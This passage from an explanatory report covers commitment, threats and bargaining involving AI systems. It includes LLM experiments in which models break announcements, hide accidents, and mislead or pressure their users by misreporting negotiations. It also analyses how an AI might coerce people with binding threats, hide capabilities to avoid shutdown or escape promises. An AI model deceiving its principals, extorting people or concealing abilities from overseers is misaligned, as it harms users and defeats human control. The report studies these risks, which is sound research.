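Making conflict less harmful may also encourage bolder demands. Suppose Aliceland appoints a negotiator who always claims the desert, while Bobbesia's negotiator still claims it a quarter of the time. With armies, the aggressive negotiator gets an average payoff of 0.75, no better than an ordinary one. With leaders only, he gets 1.75, compared with 1 for an ordinary one. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept a safe improvement only if it doesn't give the other side a reason to demand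 more, and the center is still working out what that requires.

Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this with programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default plan, and if the defaults would clash and both programs are willing to renegotiate, they look for a result that both accept. In the scheduling example, they could fall back on the third slot, which gives each owner 1. In general, each side can secure at least the worst payoff it would get in any efficient agreement, which is no worse than conceding completely. An agent can offer this fallback and still hold out for its favourite result if it believes others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

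*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea to games with no harmless substitute for conflict. Take a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9 and every other result gives them a combined 6. The drivers agree to play a mock version on paper first and to avoid a real crash whatever the result. If both choose "straight" on paper, they pay an outside investor 24 between them. This leaves each as badly off as a crash would, so they play the mock game as cautiously as the real one.

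In the mixed equilibrium, the investor collects one time in 36, so the right to the payment is worth two thirds of a point. By selling that right in advance, the drivers raise their combined expected payoff from 5.33 to 6, which is what it would be if they never crashed. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size, letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common. It also made it harder to agree on one, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

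The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably find safe improvements by themselves, but worries that the AIs or their developers may rule these improvements out by mistake. One such improvement is a surrogate goal, where an AI comes to treat the loss of something worthless as seriously as the loss of what it really values, so that others can threaten the worthless thing instead. A developer could prevent this by forbidding the AI to change its goals without human approval, if no human were left to ask. The agenda includes testing current models for such mistakes, studying how they might arise and preparing to hand some of the research to AI. Surrogate goals may work only if the AI adopts them before making other commitments.

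### Sharing secrets on conditions

Hidden information can cause conflict even when both sides can commit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army is stronger than its rival believes. The country could avoid a war by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two locations is poorly defended. The rival would then be willing to launch a sneak attack, which it would not risk if it had to guess the location. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

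A program could disclose the information only to another program whose code rules out exploiting it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that each side prefers to being punished, including all the efficient ones. Because their theorem covers so many outcomes, it doesn't single out one division, and neither does Tennenholtz's.

Forgetting may be another solution. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies AI agents that can commit to erasing what they have learned. The agents would run inside secure hardware that lets outsiders verify their code. A buyer's agent could inspect a secret, decide whether it was worth the price and delete it if there was no sale. An agent that verifiably forgot earlier offers would also find it harder to build the reputation for stubbornness that Abreu and Gul's model depends on. But researchers have extracted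 information from such hardware, for example by timing its use of memory.

### How much of the code must be readable

The results in this field require very different amounts of inspection.

| Result | What each side must be able to check |
|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's matching programs | The exact text of the other program |
| Proof-based cooperation | The full code, with enough computing power to search for proofs |
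| DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation | The precise code, including whether it follows the renegotiation template |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure | The other side's commitment device, and the truth of what it discloses |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer's safe improvement | The negotiator's binding instructions, but not how the negotiator thinks |

*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a 2025 paper on safe Pareto improvements, requires less transparency than any of these, because it uses promises that others can verify afterwards from the players' actions. Kokotajlo's race needs only agents that can learn enough about a commitment to give in to it, so imperfect transparency could allow the race without allowing the remedies.

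Duclaux and colleagues studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which eight programs receive only partial information about their opponents. When a program had to be 80% confident before cooperating, there was no fully cooperative equilibrium if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs, but the jump suggests that slightly better inspection can sometimes greatly increase cooperation.

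They also proved, more generally, that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the original game, even when players can read each other's code.

This is a serious problem for AI systems built from neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can yet determine from their billions of numerical weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately instead of proving what it will do. This can work on code too complicated for formal proof, but it may miss a disguised defection. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing an opponent's behaviour has a similar weakness, because it deters cheating only if the opponent can't tell a test from the real negotiation.

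## How current language models use threats and commitments

Researchers have to study language models' commitments by watching how the models behave, because nobody can yet identify a commitment from a model's weights. In 2026, several research groups set models against one another in crises, games and price negotiations. In most of these experiments, a model could announce a threat or a promise but nothing forced it to follow through, and very few of them gave models a commitment device.

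### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then produced a signal and an action. In the signal, the model stated what it was going to do and could include a conditional threat. The action was what it actually did, chosen from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

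Payne gave each option a score, hidden from the models, and counted an action as matching the signal if the two scores were close.

| | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

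Claude was less reliable at higher levels of the crisis. Its mildest actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but when it chose an action between a nuclear demonstration and a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time.

### How often threats worked

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats, or 27%. After the rest, they held steady or escalated. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded, but this count can include successful threats as failures. If a leader warns a rival not to cross a border and the rival stays where it is, the threat may have worked. The 27% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often did not act on them, so the figure mainly describes how opponents responded to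 that model.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was returning to the pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard for models to learn, or that models think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave models less reason to back down than a real leader would have. If both sides escalated, even with nuclear weapons, whichever went further could still win, whereas both drivers lose in a Chicken crash.

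Payne reports that both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and he gives the same figure for tactical nuclear use. Accounts of the study disagree about whether the 95% refers to nuclear use or only to signalling. The count for tactical use includes every option scored at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of those options are only threats of an all-out attack, so the number of games in which a side fired a weapon may be lower.

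### Deadlines and accidents

Twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the others could run for up to 40. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two kinds of game. Without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening an all-out strike, and it won most of its games. In one 20-turn game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched several nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to do what it said it would.

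The deadlines came with different scenarios, however. The models were told in one that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its scenario.

The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the model whose action had changed knew this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 games, and although the prompts invited models to consider admitting them, none did. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately once.

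### Promises that nothing enforces

Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in most games, but no model could bind itself, so a model's statements could affect only what its opponent expected. Two other studies tested how effective such statements are.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which models repeatedly chose whether to attack, and a single attack ended the game. A model's best outcome was to be the only attacker, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while holding back.

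| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, told there were exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could send messages | 42.5% |

War became less common when the models could send each other messages, even though the messages weren't binding. But a model couldn't read the other's message until the following round, and almost all the wars in this version began in the first round, so most of the difference arose before either model had read anything. Being told that they could communicate seems to have restrained the models more than any pledge did.

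In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models plan privately, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds. How often a model acted against its announcement depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 97% of the time in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but 15% of the time in one where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in the least-effort game, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 98.6% of the time in a game about visiting a crowded bar. Where models broke their announcements most often, they had usually already planned in private to do something else.

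Some broken announcements did no harm. In the restaurant game, Llama models announced expensive orders and then chose cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. The more serious problem appeared in mixed groups, where some models treated announcements as binding and others ignored them. The resulting earnings gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A sincere threat could similarly fail if the model receiving it treats all announcements as empty.

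### Experiments with contracts

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple games, comes closest to testing how models react to an opponent's commitment. In some versions of Chicken, each model's prompt described a binding agreement that committed the other side to swerve. Models often responded by going straight, and the crash rate rose from 6% to 38%, compared with 26% when the other side had only sent a message.

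The models reacted much as theory predicts, but they collided because the contract existed only in the prompt. A contract that actually bound either driver to swerve would have prevented the collision.

However, this was a commitment to give way, and bargaining leverage comes from committing to stand firm. No experiment with these models or the newest ones has turned up in which one model must decide whether to swerve when it can see that another is bound to go straight, though one may exist.

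Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave models a working commitment device. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares. Each move used up a chip of the square's colour, and the players often needed chips that only the other had. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but on average the six models failed to keep about a third of these promises. In another version, they could first negotiate a contract, which the program enforced by transferring the chips automatically. A player who didn't have the chips it had promised scored zero.

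These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. The stronger player could have demanded something in return for helping but usually failed to. It did better under a different contract, which transferred points instead of chips. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers under this contract came out 7.4 points ahead on average, although nothing bound them to walk away if the other player refused.

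In Wyse and colleagues' study, both players had to agree to every contract, so neither could use one to coerce the other. The same is true of *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that contracts and trusted mediators were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate in games where they otherwise defected. Both studies show that models can use commitment to benefit both sides, but they don't test whether a model can use it to take a larger share. The models in Wyse and colleagues' study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also well behind the best available in 2026.

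### Haggling and training to haggle

Models can also gain an advantage in bargaining without commitments. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of models haggled over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Sometimes one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own. The uninformed side did better with all five models tested, although in theory the informed side should. When both players were Claude Opus 4.7, a buyer that didn't know the seller's minimum took 69% of the available gains and the seller took 28%, with the rest lost when talks failed.

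Informed players often made misleading claims but then conceded towards their opponents' ambitious opening offers. This recalls Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. But the researchers decided which players lacked information, so the result doesn't show that a model would choose to remain uninformed.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the profit it made. When they trained only the seller, it became less honest, and in one version its average price exceeded the most the buyer should have paid. The untrained buyer accepted these deals at a loss.

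When one model was trained to play both roles, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split. The two sides also closed fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of the available total. They bargained aggressively through the prices they offered, while their messages remained bland. As in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, toughness on both sides wasted part of the available gains, though here neither side had made a commitment. The result comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models might learn to bargain differently.

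A user can also change how a model bargains without training it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models. The patience levels written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A firm that needs a quick deal could therefore instruct its agent to bargain as if it could wait, much as Schelling's principals appointed agents whose incentives differed from their own. In the experiment, both sides knew the patience levels, whereas a real firm would have to persuade its opponent that the patience was genuine.

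### What these simulations can show

Small changes in wording can alter the results. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the same stories, models chose the action that was best for everyone about 11 percentage points less often in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. When playing that leader, both Gemini and Claude wrote about using their unpredictability as a tool. Payne replies that the models kept their distinct styles whichever leader they played. That is good evidence of differences between the models, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave under a different prompt.

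The models also had nothing to lose. A model that starts a simulated nuclear war isn't harmed by it, and even the student in Jena who turned down 4 euros gave up more than any of these models did. A model acting for a real company might be more cautious, or it might treat the company's money like points in a game.

A language model that reasons like Schelling may be repeating him, because language models learn from large collections of text that include Cold War strategy. Payne suggests this may be why models treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. So their talk of credibility and resolve is not independent evidence for Schelling's theory. It still matters, because people who use such models as advisers or negotiators may get Cold War reasoning whether or not it suits the situation.

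The findings also become outdated quickly. Payne's paper appeared in February 2026, and within months Miceli-Barone and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5. Even when it was new, Payne's study could not have measured any model's behavior precisely, because it included only 21 games. Comparisons within a study, such as Chupilkin's between games with and without a known end, may remain valid longer than the individual percentages, because the same models played under both sets of rules.

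None of these studies separates the effect of making a threat from the effect of being bound to carry it out. Researchers could test this by having a model make the same threat in two versions of a game. In one, opponents can see that a program will carry out the threat, and in the other, the model can back down. If opponents gave way equally often in both versions, they would be responding only to the threat.

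## Whether an AI bargaining with people would gain by binding itself

Researchers who worry about advanced AI usually expect it to gain options rather than give them up. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would all want resources, because resources help with almost any goal. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, the best plan for most goals keeps more options open.

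Suppose a machine must go through one of two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second leads to a room where the machine can choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the second door 75% of the time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites both works to support the premise that a powerful AI would always have a use for more resources.

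This machine acts alone, and its abilities don't affect which doors are open. In bargaining, other people control the doors and can see what the machine is able to do. Suppose they would rather keep the second door shut, but would open it if the machine would otherwise do no work for them. If the machine can use the first door, they unlock only that one. If it has visibly made itself unable to fit through the first door, they open the second. The machine has then given up one option and gained three, so even an AI that wants as many options as possible may have a reason to remove one.

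The argument for keeping options open still applies, because an AI that binds itself can't act on what it learns later. It loses most when it has misjudged the people it is bargaining with.

### What an AI might gain

Human negotiators get tired, want to be liked and need to go home, but a program can repeat the same demand a thousand times without any of these pressures.

High stakes may also help the AI. As Kokotajlo notes in *The Commitment Races problem*, people who would normally refuse to give in to a threat, for fear of inviting more, may give in when a single dispute matters enough. The AI itself may have little reason to care about future goodwill, for example if it expects its developer to replace it within months.

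An AI could also bind itself by delegating its side of the talks to a simpler program with no power to concede. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how AI agents could serve as commitment devices for others, because they can carry out instructions with conditions too complex for an ordinary contract. It also warns that such commitments could enable extortion and leave people with no recourse if something went wrong.

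### An illustration

Suppose an AI expects a share s of some gain if it bargains normally, and considers binding itself to demand a larger share D. People notice the commitment with probability v and, if they notice, yield with probability a. Otherwise the talks break down and the AI gets nothing. On average it gets v × a × D, so the AI gains from the commitment only if v × a × D is greater than s.

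With invented values of 0.9 for D, 0.5 for s, 0.8 for v and 0.6 for a, the AI averages 0.43, less than the 0.5 it would get by bargaining normally. Asking for less may not help, because one person in five doesn't notice the commitment. Any demand below 0.625 therefore earns less than normal bargaining, even if everyone who notices gives in. A larger demand will meet more resistance, as it did in the laboratory.

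The AI may also lose something it already has if bargaining breaks down. If that loss is c, the AI's average becomes v × a × D − (1 − v × a) × c.

| Case | AI's average |
|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.50 |
| Commitment, with the values above | 0.43 |
| Breakdown also costs the AI 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Breakdown costs only people, and 90% of those who notice yield | 0.65 |
| Breakdown costs the AI 0.5, and 90% of those who notice yield | 0.51 |

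The threat of a damaging breakdown therefore helps the AI only if it makes people yield often enough to offset the AI's own risk. If the AI would lose more than 1.1 in a breakdown, it can't gain from the commitment even if everyone who notices it yields.

The AI could raise its average to 0.53 with a commitment that takes effect only once people have acknowledged it, because it would then get its usual 0.5 from those who hadn't noticed. But people would have a reason to refuse to look at the commitment, as many of Poulsen's participants in Copenhagen learned to do.

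### What people can do about a threat

These numbers all depend on people being able to recognise the commitment, but a model that can't back down may look the same as one that is bluffing. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects such information failures to be especially likely between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts.

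A developer may also be able to undo an AI's commitment by retraining or halting the model, whereas a driver in Chicken can't put the other driver's steering wheel back on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolating models during research, monitoring their behaviour and blocking harmful uses. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. In a policy statement, OpenAI also promised to press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

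These measures show that a developer can stop a training run, but not that it could stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere, or that it would halt a profitable product over a modest demand. Still, they make threats risky for an AI. To gain leverage, it must show that it has aims of its own and the means to pursue them, which would persuade a developer to shut it down. It could hide its abilities to avoid this, but then it couldn't use them as a threat. Mohseni proves that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then under certain conditions every such AI will hide its abilities, whether or not its goals match theirs.

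People can also commit first. A legislature could forbid companies from conceding anything to an AI that threatens harm, and an AI that knew about the law would have less reason to make the threat. The law would be most believable when the threatened loss is small. An AI that could shut down a country's hospitals might expect the legislature to make an exception. The law would also need a way to tell a threat from a hard bargain, as would an AI that refuses all threats.

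Some of this protection already exists by accident. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that the people with access to an AI often lack the authority to give it what it wants. A safety researcher who can't hand over money or computing power is a poor target for extortion, but also can't make the AI a valuable promise.

### An AI too strong to need a deal

A much stronger AI might get most of what it wanted without a commitment. In Mohseni's model, as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people's share falls to the greater of what they would get if the talks failed and the minimum that keeps them useful to the AI. If an AI expected ordinary bargaining to give it 95% of the gains, it would do better with a binding demand for everything only if people noticed and yielded more than 95% of the time.

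How much people could still demand depends on how much the AI needs them and how much they can damage its plans. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. People then need a fifth of the total to live as well as they did before AI, under the function Mohseni uses for calculations. An AI that neither needs nor cares about them will leave them that much only if they can destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. As AI grows more capable, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output.

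The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful, arguing in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) that under surprisingly weak conditions, even a superintelligence bent on acquiring wealth would not take everything. One of his reasons is the old argument that a ruler who gets a share of everything a population produces loses by ruining that population. This holds as long as human output adds to what the AI can get. If the AI could make more productive use of the land and energy that people rely on, it would have a reason to take them.

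### Promises that the AI would want to keep

An AI can gain far more by binding itself to a promise than by binding itself to a threat. Suppose people now get 40 from AI and the AI gets 10. If development continues, the total will grow to 200, but the AI will be strong enough to leave people only 20. They foresee this and halt development, so the AI stays at 10. If it could bind itself to leave them 60, they would let development continue and it would get 140.

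Mohseni proves more generally that if the AI can commit in advance to how it will divide later gains, people never halt development when continuing could have made both sides better off. People would also gladly help an AI prove that it was unable to break a promise, whereas they have reason to ignore or disable a threat.

An AI that makes a binding promise may later be clever enough to escape it. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt development, since the AI will have more say over the terms of any device built later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives another reason to make some agreements early. Two parties may both be willing to share while neither knows who will come out ahead, but the winner has less reason to agree afterwards.

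An AI's promise alone may have little credibility. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can create and delete AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the lasting reputation that gives a person reason to keep promises.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

Much recent work on deals concerns AIs that are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with their developers' goals, but too weak to seize power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers one with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. A more capable successor, possibly with different goals, will soon replace it. People and the early AI may therefore both want to stop the successor from taking over. In return for payment, the early AI could reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes.

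*A taxonomy of barriers* sorts what an AI might offer people in a deal by how easily they can check it. They can check evidence of misalignment at once, and one copy of the model can supply it in a single conversation. They may not be able to judge the quality of safety research for months or years. A promise not to seize power is the hardest to rely on, because nearly every copy of the model must keep it for a long time. Some models also behave as if they had different goals in different contexts, so an agreement with one copy may not bind the rest.

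A deal that would benefit both sides can fail if each doubts that the other will keep its word. Suppose an AI would help for a payment of 10, and its help would be worth 60 to people. If the AI thinks people are only 25% likely to pay, they must offer at least 40. If people think the AI is only 50% likely to do the work, they will offer at most 30. No price is then acceptable to both, although any price between 10 and 60 would be if they trusted each other. Raising the offer may not help, since Redwood Research notes that an implausibly generous offer is harder to believe.

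AIs have good reasons to doubt human promises. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes them as very vulnerable to deception because people have so much control over them. A developer can invent an offer to see how a model reacts, or train it on false documents until it believes them. Even if the offered money is real, the AI has no legal standing to defend it, and a later government or company board could take it back. An AI may also reveal that it is misaligned just by negotiating, and by default it won't remember the negotiation afterwards.

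Since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to make such promises enforceable. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold the payment and represent the AI. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) relies on human proxies who promise to act for the AI and have an ordinary contract with the developer.

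| Proposal | Who holds the right to payment | Whom the AI has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein | The AI | Courts, to side with an AI against people |
| Redwood Research | A foundation | Its trustees |
| Nardo | Human proxies | The proxies, and courts that enforce ordinary contracts |

Nardo's scheme needs the least change in the law, but it would fail if the AI trusted no one or if the legal system collapsed. All three schemes promise the AI something in the future, when human promises are least reliable. *A taxonomy of barriers* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete quickly, such as evidence of misalignment in exchange for a payment that people can't reverse. It also suggests telling every model, aligned or not, to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that taking part wouldn't reveal whether it was. These small deals wouldn't solve the problem of making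 a lasting promise, but they would give later AIs a record of people paying what they owed.

### Bargaining for a human principal

An AI may also bargain for a person, in which case the person stands to gain from its commitments. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of such agents, assumes that a user gives the agent authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome. Revealing private information can undo the benefit of firmness, because an agent that discloses the lowest price its user would take shows the other side how far to push.

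Liang and Xu suggest that an owner could turn ordinary limits on an AI agent, such as a cap on bargaining rounds or a check that blocks unprofitable deals, into commitment devices. But a buyer who can phone the owner and ask for an exception has little reason to give way to the agent. Nobody has yet tested such limits as commitment devices in a working company.

AI agents sometimes claim limits their owners never set. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight models. In some negotiations an agent had only written instructions, while in others it could consult a user, played by another model, who had to approve the final deal. Agents with a user presented a flexible preference as fixed in 17.35% of negotiations, while agents without a user did so in 2.92%. One user described a figure as "a strong target,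 not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

Claiming a false limit brought little benefit. Its correlation with an agent's payout was only 0.08, although agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. That gain disappeared when the user replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", so it seems to have come from what users told their agents. Both agents ran on the same model, and a false limit might work better against a less suspicious opponent. But the owner could also lose a good deal if the other side believed the limit and walked away.

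Owners have their own reason to hesitate before letting an agent bind them. In 14.3% of the negotiations with a user, the agent misled or pressured that user at least once, most often by misreporting the talks. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An owner who must approve the final deal can catch some of these errors, but that owner also keeps the power to change the agent's position, which makes the agent's demands less firm.

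The agent's character also affects whether others believe its owner's promises. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that if AI agents are willing to break the law for their principals, others will trust those principals' commitments less. For example, two countries might agree to share the profits from advanced AI rather than race to build it, but neither could rely on the agreement if the other's AI would help it cheat. An owner who wants to be believed therefore benefits from an agent that would refuse an order to break the owner's promises.
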